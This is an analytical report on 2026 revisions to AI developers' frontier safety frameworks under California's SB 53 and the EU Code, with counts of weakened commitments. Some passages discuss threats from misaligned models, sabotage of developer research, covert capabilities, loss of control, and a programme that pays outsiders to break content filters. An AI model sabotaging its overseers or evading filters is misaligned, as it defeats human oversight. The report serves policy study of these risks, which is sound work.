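| Size of harm | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None |
| Baseline | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | Information easy to find online | None |
| Test result | None published | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | None |

Neither of xAI's numerical limits measured a dangerous ability, so dropping them reduced protection only slightly. But it removed the means to tell whether xAI was keeping its promise, which anyone with access to a Grok model could have checked by running MASK.

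xAI became more forthcoming about cyberattacks. In December it relied on outside tests that placed its models below a human professional. In June it wrote that frontier models can already give "meaningful uplift" in reconnaissance, writing exploits, planning and carrying out an attack, and that this helps both less skilled attackers and well-funded groups. Here there are actors and steps, though no test. It also expanded its list of attackers who might steal its models, adding insiders and state-sponsored groups to the non-state thief of the earlier version.

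xAI says it has developed risk scenarios covering the causes, harms and safeguards for its most serious risks, as the Code's Measure 2.2 calls for, but it has published none of them. In the same document, it repeats its older view that exact scenarios for loss of control are speculative and hard to specify, so it is unclear how detailed the private scenarios are on that subject.

Zhu counted 44 material changes in the June revision, 24 of which weakened a commitment, and found no changelog, post or statement explaining any of them. Stelling and colleagues had warned that without a changelog, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it. xAI considered itself subject to SB 53 in December, and removing every numerical limit is hard to describe as immaterial, so the company appears to have owed the public a justification within 30 days. It may have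 sent a justification to the AI Office, but the June document does not mention California.

### Developers without a separate document

No other developer had published a compliance document by September 2026, when Zhu's collection of framework versions ends. Microsoft added the new requirements to its existing framework in a February 2026 revision. The appendix of thresholds now covers loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as CBRN weapons, cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve, which is the legal minimum. Its changelog attributes the new schedule to "regulatory obligations".

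Google also kept to a single document, its Frontier Safety Framework, and issued a new version in April 2026. Amazon's only published framework dates from February 2025, although Amazon signed the Code, whose list of risks is longer than Amazon's. Mistral also signed and has published nothing that Zhu counted as a framework. These companies may still have written what the Code requires, since they can file a full framework privately. SB 53 would require Amazon to publish more only if it has trained a model above the law's computing threshold.

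### Separating California's influence from the EU's

Anthropic and xAI each wrote first for California and later extended their documents, so their revisions show which law led them to add which risk. SB 53 does not mention manipulation, and neither Anthropic's December announcement nor xAI's December framework listed it as a category. Anthropic had tiers for it by March. xAI added it in June, with a footnote attributing the term to the Code. OpenAI and Microsoft also added it in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI cited the Code as a reason for writing its document.

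The EU's rules led the companies to list manipulation as a risk, but a legal deadline could not give them a threat model. New research on how AI manipulates people could in principle explain four such additions in five months, but it would presumably have given the companies something to test. Manipulation is the least developed category in every framework where its contents can be judged. OpenAI gives it no tiers. xAI has a separate passage on each of the other three risks but none on manipulation. Anthropic has tiers for it, but had described them as nascent.

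California's influence is clearest in the size of harm, where OpenAI and xAI adopted the law's figures or similar ones. This improves one of the six elements but commits a company to little, because the figure triggers nothing unless it is tied to a threshold.

xAI's lost limits are the hardest change to assign. A company that can pay a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to remove a number that a stranger could test, and SB 53 had been in force for six months. The Code pushes the other way by demanding measurable tiers, yet the limits disappeared in the version written for the Code. The simplest reading is that xAI rebuilt the document around the Code's headings, a month before the AI Office gained its powers to fine, and filled them with the Code's own sentences. Under that reading nobody had to decide against the numbers. The Code's headings call for a description of how a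 company accepts risk, and a public description can satisfy a reader who checks headings without containing a single limit.

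## Main frameworks revised in 2026

Five developers also revised their main frameworks in the first seven months of 2026. Microsoft published a new version in February, Anthropic published five between February and July, Meta and Google DeepMind each published one in April, and Naver published one in July. Anthropic had moved its legal obligations into a separate document, so its policy shows what a developer writes when regulators don't set the headings. The other four each used one document for every purpose.

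### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, in practice, Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, regardless of what its competitors did.

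Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, still matches dangerous abilities to safeguards in a table, but now splits the safeguards into two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

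The two columns differ widely in the row on novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the industry column, a developer should make a strong argument that misuse of the product or theft of the model's weights will not make attackers, even well-funded ones, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels for protecting weights. In its own column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses of the model, and research on the most worrying attack pathways to share with policymakers, but it does not promise the fourth security level.

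An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk. In the second, every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, and Anthropic would wait until its own precautions matched or exceeded theirs. Neither promise applies if one capable competitor is careless, which is the situation the rewrite was meant for.

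Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic could still pause in such a case. Version 3.1, issued in April, states that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Anthropic says this was already true.

### Threat models that lost detail

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework made the scale of a catastrophe, one element of its threat models, less specific. Version 1.0 had described a catastrophe as causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.0, catastrophic risk means the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic writes that it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions such as California's in its compliance documents. OpenAI and xAI became more specific by adopting the California law's figures or similar ones.

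Anthropic also dropped its promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the rewrite. Anthropic had used the list to monitor cyberattack capabilities. Version 3.0 has two thresholds for weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks, which now appear only in the compliance document. The weapons thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, whereas version 2.1 also covered radiological and nuclear ones.

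Since March 2025, Anthropic's policy had contained two thresholds for AI research, a lower one for automating entry-level work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that reaching this conclusion required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only the higher threshold. Under the earlier policy, if a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to show how it limited the risks from misaligned models. The new sabotage row in version 3.0 calls for a similar argument. Anthropic suggested that it might be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds.

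The most general loss of specificity is in testing. Anthropic now writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. For most thresholds, it had already replaced prespecified tests in October 2024 with a general case that a model is far from the danger. It argued then that fixed tests can miss new risks and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one.

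### Threat models that gained detail

In May, after the rewrite, Anthropic made the threshold for novel weapons much more exact in Version 3.3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new wording.

| Element | February 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams", as an example | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
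| Help from the model | "Significantly help" | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
| Steps | Create or obtain, then deploy | Design, verification, formulation, dissemination |
| Size of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Test result | None | None |

The new wording is more precise on five of the six elements. It also names the stages of a biological attack without giving instructions, so caution alone does not explain why other published biological threat models include no steps.

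It is less clear whether the threshold became stricter. A weapon as deadly as COVID-19 is now enough to qualify, which brings in more cases, but the model must also stand in for a leading specialist. A model that made a capable team work a third faster might have counted as significant help in February but might not count now. Anthropic attributed the change to its own threat modelling and did not mention a law.

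Anthropic also changed its definition of automated research twice in the five months after the rewrite. In April, it clarified that the threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. In July, it revised the definition more fully. The threshold is now crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve and automation plausibly accounts for much of it.

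In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally use three times more computing power each year and make their algorithms three times more efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold a year. At twice that pace, they would make two years' progress in one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold. Anthropic compares progress with both the pace it would expect and the fastest pace it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

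In the July revision, Anthropic also decided not to count the threshold as crossed if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but help from AI doubles it again, so that capabilities improve exactly as fast as before. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect a runaway acceleration. The opposing concern is that AI would be doing an enormous share of the work, and the pace could double as soon as the shortage ended. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

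### Threat models in the risk reports

Anthropic now publishes much of its threat modelling in a separate Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must specify the threat models, give evidence of what each AI model can do, describe the safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the AI models' benefits justify that risk.

The reports are far more detailed than any framework. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It describes specific pathways to harm, makes eight claims, and assesses the risk from each pathway. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling itself is sufficient.

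A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models and safeguards at one date, whereas a framework sets out what will happen when a model improves. Readers can now judge much better whether the company's current reasoning is sound, but they have less information about what finding would make it stop. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to keep to the safeguards it describes or to report noteworthy changes.

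The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, can also request a review. Reviewers would receive the full text, with cuts only for legal reasons, and would publish their disagreements. They could therefore check a threat model that the public cannot see. Neither SB 53 nor the Code gives this task to any independent organisation.

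### The dispute over fixed commitments

Anthropic mainly argues that safety at the frontier is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It would prefer outside bodies to judge whether each developer's safety argument is good enough, through regulation or, in the meantime, through auditors and standards organisations.

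Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments", but argued that the company could always revise its policy and had reserved the right to withdraw key promises if other developers did not make similar ones.

The policy's history gives some support to flexibility. The five autonomy tasks in version 1.0, the most exact threshold in any early framework, lasted thirteen months. In October 2024, Anthropic turned them into a checkpoint for further testing after concluding that the abilities they measured did not justify the stronger safeguards. In the same revision, it reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late because its testers were improving their methods. It then extended the interval from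 three months to six, replacing a poor rule that penalized a short delay for better testing.

Most of the critics' case is about the pause, which neither example addresses. Before the rewrite, Stelling and colleagues argued that a framework should commit the developer to pausing if it cannot achieve the safeguards it needs. They wrote that an explicit limit on acceptable risk gives outsiders a fixed point from which to see standards slip, and that discretionary wording makes a company's decisions hard to predict. A "strong argument" for safety is discretionary in this sense. Anthropic admits that different parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, but it judges its own argument until an outside body exists.

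Zhu's figures strengthen the objection. The rewrite weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Anthropic explained at length why it ended its unilateral pause commitment, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes, even in general terms.

Karnofsky's reply is accurate about the old text, but it does not answer the criticism. Even a revocable promise has value if breaking it is embarrassing, because a company that would have to announce the breach will try harder to avoid it. Anthropic knows this, since it says the earlier policy was a "forcing function" and wants its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, to be one too.

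The disagreement is about whether one company's pause makes the world safer. As with the 2025 clauses about rivals, the argument from competition is stronger for misuse than for a model that sabotages its own developer's research, but Anthropic applies it to all four thresholds.

### What Anthropic did in the autumn

There is no public sign that any of the five developers issued another version of its main framework between August and early December 2026. Anthropic changed its plans instead. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company achieved one goal almost three months early. It had promised an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological filters that would match the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to break the filters. This goal is more specific than any threshold in the policy because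 it has a baseline and a testable result. Anthropic could be this specific because the goal concerns its own work, over which it has some control.

In the Roadmap, Anthropic also announced a policy on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company wrote that rules for stopping the deployment of dangerous models may need an addition on the speed of research.

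The automated research threshold then had its first real test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two documents that Anthropic dated a day apart. In the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it added to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research.

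Version 3.4 permits this reading, since it counts a doubling that Anthropic merely expects. But the appendix's promises to delay apply only once a company has a highly capable model, and so does the mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted report. Anthropic may not have foreseen that a company can meet the threshold through its pace before it has any model that triggers those promises.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had slowed down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a report that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from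 November to January.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that contained the announcement, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes laws with five elements, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Fixed limits in law would bind every developer at once, which Anthropic had said in February a private promise could not do.

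Supporters of the rewrite can point out that Anthropic slowed down even though no commitment required it to. Critics can answer that Anthropic also chose when to slow down and for how long, and that nobody could have worked out a six-week delay from the policy. Both are right, but the critics' point bears more directly on specificity, meaning how much an outsider can derive from the text.

### Google DeepMind adds an earlier level

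Google DeepMind's revision is one of the few that strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Zhu counted ten that became stronger, six that became weaker and eleven that were new. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is dated 17 April, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still listed it as the newest version in July.

Google DeepMind's main addition is a set of Tracked Capability Levels in certain fields. AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects statements by AI companies, quotes the company as saying the new level will help it spot and evaluate potential risks. These levels can show outsiders that a model is approaching danger, as could the lower levels that OpenAI deleted a year earlier. The new levels make the threat model more specific only if the developer also describes who could do what with a model at that level.

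Google DeepMind also tightened security for models that cross a misuse threshold. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analyst describes the new standard as RAND's second security level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The analyst welcomed both changes but found the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement. The company also merged its sections on misalignment and AI research, which follows naturally from its 2025 concern about models that do much of a company's research.

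The EU Code probably influenced this revision, since Google had signed it. The Code requires signatories to guard their models against a well-funded outside team, and the new security standard addresses the same kind of attacker. The Code also requires a changelog. Google DeepMind had explained its September 2025 revision only in a prose announcement, but in April it listed individual changes. The Code is specific on both points. By contrast, the company attributed the new levels to its own need to notice risks.

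### Meta covers more and forbids less

On 8 April, Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta still starts from specific catastrophic outcomes in each area, the method that produced its eight threat scenarios in 2025. Zhu found that Meta added 57 commitments, strengthened 13, and weakened or dropped 11.

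The most important change to an existing rule concerns the high threshold, for models that bring a catastrophic scenario closer without enabling it. Meta changed its instruction for these models from "Do not release" in 2025 to "Deploy with mitigations" in 2026. It can now release a model that the 2025 rule would have kept inside the company, provided that the model's safeguards are good enough.

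The new rule is defensible in itself, and Anthropic and OpenAI had long allowed releases above a threshold if strong protections were in place. It suits a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer controls the filters and monitoring, but it is much harder to defend for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. Meta had built its reputation in AI on releasing weights. The new rule permits more than the old one, even though the threat model can be as detailed as before.

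Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version of the company's framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and attributes the changes to the growing power of its models. The choice of risks suggests that SB 53 was also an influence, since the framework's three risk areas correspond closely to the law's three pathways and both leave out harmful manipulation.

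Meta's omission of manipulation is the best available evidence of what the EU Code contributed. By mid-2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all signed the Code's safety chapter, and each covered manipulation in a published document. Meta had refused to sign and did not cover it. If new research or public concern had led developers to add manipulation, Meta would have had as much reason as any of them to do so, because it runs some of the world's largest social networks. Meta may deal with manipulation in other policies, since it describes the framework as complementing its work in other areas, but it did not treat manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

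### Microsoft credits the law, and Naver leaves the question open

Microsoft is the only one of the five to attribute a change in its main framework directly to the law. It cited the law for moving from six-monthly to yearly reviews. Neither SB 53 nor the Code forbids more frequent reviews, so Microsoft could have complied with both while keeping its six-month promise.

Anthropic revised its policy four times in the five months after its rewrite, twice to correct the same definition. A developer that waits twelve months between reviews would keep such an error through several generations of models. Zhu counted nine commitments that Microsoft's revision weakened or dropped, four that it strengthened and eight that it added, including the new risk categories. The only change explicitly credited to a law was to the timetable, where the law prompted a weaker commitment.

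Naver published version 2.0 of its framework in July. By Zhu's count, it materially changed 15 existing commitments, weakening or removing 11 and strengthening four. Zhu also counted nine additions, but this is probably too many, because the 2024 version is public only as an English summary and some of them may have been in the original.

South Korea's AI Basic Act had taken effect in January 2026. It requires companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power to assess and reduce the models' risks throughout their lifetimes. The Act came before Naver's revision and could have influenced it, but the timing is the only evidence that it did. Zhu names only the EU and California as places where the frameworks themselves have gained legal force, and companies can meet the Korean duty to manage risk without rewriting a public document. Naver also had its own reasons to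 revise its framework, which dated from 2024, when it was among the first companies to publish one after the Seoul summit.

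## A count of changes across all framework versions

The counts of weakened and strengthened commitments given so far for single revisions all come from Zhu's *Silent Revision*, which applied the same rules to every developer. The totals show whether the frameworks became weaker or stronger overall, and whether that direction changed once SB 53 applied. They show less about threat models, because *Silent Revision* measured whether someone who read only a developer's own account of a revision could tell what had changed.

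### What counts as a change

Zhu collected 43 files from twelve developers. Nine are replacements that a developer uploaded under an old version label, and three are Korean texts of Naver's framework, which leaves 31 distinct versions. These form 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced 12 of the pairs in full.

Zhu counted commitments, meaning any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how firmly the company binds itself, what it discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength did not count. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu classed it as weakened.

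The 12 pairs yielded 710 commitments, about a quarter of which were new in the later version.

### Three in four changes weakened a commitment

The older versions contained 536 commitments, of which 306 changed materially. Of those 306, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a non-binding section, though only eight moved. As a share of all 536 commitments, about 43 percent became weaker, disappeared, or moved, 14 percent became stronger, and 43 percent stayed materially the same.

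The result does not depend on any single developer, since leaving out each one in turn gives between 67 and 78 percent. Leaving out the 54 mixed changes gives 70 percent. But the count gives every commitment equal weight, so Microsoft's switch from six-monthly to yearly reviews counts as much as Meta's decision to allow the release of models above its high threshold.

Sixty-nine of the material changes concerned thresholds or triggers, and Zhu found that these repeatedly lost a number. Some of the lost numbers, such as Google DeepMind's doubling and xAI's limit on lying, measured a model's performance. Others determined when a company would test. Until 2026, Anthropic required a full assessment when a model had improved fourfold in "effective compute", a measure of scale that also credits better algorithms. It now issues risk reports at fixed intervals. Naver dropped its rule of testing every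 three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. The study does not give a count of the thresholds that lost a number.

### Why a weaker commitment can contain a sharper threat model

The count excludes sentences that describe risks or define terms, which make up much of a threat model. A developer could name an attacker, list the steps of an attack and quantify the harm without changing any commitment. Thresholds and triggers, the category closest to threat models, account for only 14 percent of all material changes.

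xAI's revision of August 2025 shows how far the two can diverge. Stelling and colleagues called its five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon the leading practice in the industry, yet the same revision weakened more commitments than it strengthened.

More precise wording can count as a weakening. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and in the next version promises to test whether science students can grow one named bacterium with the model's help. An outsider can design a test only from the second promise. But the second promise covers fewer dangers, so under Zhu's rules the scope has narrowed, and the narrowing outweighs the gain in precision. Some of the 54 mixed changes may be of this kind.

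Zhu's count of directions leaves out the seven untraced pairs. Anthropic had published a redline, a copy that marks every edit, for five of them, so Zhu treated those revisions as fully disclosed. One of the five is the May 2026 revision, which sharpened Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind's first revision, which introduced dated baselines, is also untraced. The 75 percent therefore leaves out two of the revisions that made thresholds easier to test.

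### What the developers' accounts left out

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. The account could be a changelog, a version history, a redline or an announcement. Posts by employees in a personal capacity did not qualify, so Zhu excluded Karnofsky's defence of Anthropic's rewrite.

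Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account; the other four are all xAI's. Those eight contained 392 material changes:

- Developers fully identified 140. Meta's changelog, for example, gives both the old and the new rule for models above the high threshold.
- They partly identified 134. Microsoft's changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that reviews became less frequent.
- They did not identify 118 at all. In 2023 OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to test its models. Only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation survived in 2025, and none of the twelve changes that OpenAI listed mentions it.

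The last two groups together make up 64 percent. Longer explanations did not reliably identify more of the changes. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite, at more than 14,000 words, did not fully identify 67 percent of the changes, while Google DeepMind's 358-word changelog of April 2026 missed 48 percent. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to do better, but this is based on only eight pairs.

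Developers failed to fully identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones. They left out similar shares entirely, 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings. Most of the gap arises because they were more likely to mention a weakening without making clear that it was one. Zhu does not infer a motive, since the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in the new parts.

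Some changes went unexplained because the developer did not present them as a revision. By late March 2025 Meta had replaced its February framework with a different text under the same version number. The new text covered only models that exceed the most advanced ones, whereas the old text also covered models that match them. Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model, which bears directly on how the threat model worked. The condition had referred to significant help towards a catastrophic outcome and now referred to a threat scenario.

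The 64 percent figure is less reliable than the 75 percent figure. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding and three repeat rounds, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Two other Claude models then independently coded a sample of fifty commitments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with the final codes was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on its direction. It was only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. Rechecking the disputed cases lowered the share of changes that developers did not mention at all from 53 to 30 percent, but lowered the broader figure only from 67 to 64 percent.

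Zhu was the only human coder and had also written the coding rules. All the models came from Anthropic, whose framework accounts for 117 of the 306 traced changes. There is no sign that this tilted the result in Anthropic's favour, since the share of weakenings falls to 67 percent when those changes are excluded.

### Before and after SB 53 took effect

SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes since 1 January 2026. Zhu split the revisions at that date.

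| Measure | Revisions before 2026 | Revisions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that the developer's account did not fully identify | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
| Changes that it did not mention at all | 35 of 153 (23%) | 83 of 239 (35%) |
| Changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |

After the law took effect, the accounts appear to have become less complete and the revisions slightly less one-sided. Neither shift can be attributed to the law.

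The percentages are based on hundreds of changes, but the changes within one revision are not independent, because the same people made them at the same time for the same reasons. In effect, the first two rows compare three revisions with five. Of the 56 ways to pick three revisions out of eight, 11 produce a rise of at least seven points in the first row, so a rise that large would appear about one time in five if the date made no difference.

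The two groups also contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published accounts in both periods. The share of changes that Anthropic did not fully identify rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's share fell from 75 to 48 percent. The share of weakenings in 2026 depends heavily on which revisions are included. It would be 60 percent without Anthropic's rewrite and 77 percent without Meta's revision.

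The dividing line also matches legal pressure poorly. xAI wrote its framework of 30 December 2025 to comply with SB 53, but the framework falls in the earlier group by two days. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision is also in the earlier group, although Google had already signed the EU Code. Naver's revision is in the later group, although there is no evidence that SB 53 covers the company.

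A much larger sample might still show no effect on the accounts, because the law requires a justification, not a list of edits. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Such a list would have revealed that Google DeepMind had dropped its doubling figure, a change the company had announced as a sharpening. The company still would not have had to replace the figure with anything an outsider could test.

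### Comparing developers by legal exposure

A better comparison would be between developers that face the rules and those that don't. The table groups the traced 2026 revisions by whether the developer had signed the EU Code and whether SB 53 probably applies to it.

| Legal exposure | Developers | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or moved | New commitments | Not fully identified |
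|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the full EU Code | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | 89 | 71 (80%) | 45 | 66% |
| Signed only the Code's safety chapter | xAI | 34 | 24 (71%) | 10 | No account |
| Did not sign; SB 53 probably applies | Meta | 24 | 11 (46%) | 57 | 67% |
| Did not sign; no sign that SB 53 applies | Naver | 15 | 11 (73%) | 9 | 71% |

The groups are approximate. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded SB 53's computing threshold, though it expected other major companies to cross it soon. Developers in the first two rows may also fall under SB 53. Signing the Code may also reduce some burdens. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines than other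 developers.

Anthropic accounts for almost all of the table's apparent pattern, in which the companies under the most rules weakened their frameworks most, with Meta as the exception among the large developers. Within the first group, the share of weakenings was 93 percent for Anthropic, 69 percent for Microsoft and 38 percent for Google DeepMind, a wider range than the one between groups. Without Anthropic, the group's share drops to 52 percent, close to Meta's. Naver, which appears to face neither set of rules, weakened its framework more than Meta did.

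The share of weakening was also high before the rules. It was 82 percent in Anthropic's first revision, in October 2024, and 94 percent in OpenAI's revision of April 2025, which preceded the final Code. In 2026 the accounts were about equally incomplete in each group that published one, between 66 and 71 percent, so companies with a legal duty to explain changes did not give visibly more complete accounts than those without one.

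Exposure may have affected whether a developer revised its main framework at all. Of the seven framework publishers that signed at least the Code's safety chapter, four (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) issued a new version between August 2025 and September 2026. Of the five that did not sign, two (Meta and Naver) issued one in that period. The difference is small. The signatories also include most of the companies with the strongest models, and those companies have more reason to revise anyway.

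Coverage of harmful manipulation is the only difference that clearly follows exposure. Five signatories had added it by mid-2026, and Meta had not. This difference barely shows up in a count of commitments, because a new danger can add the same number of lines whether or not it has exact thresholds.
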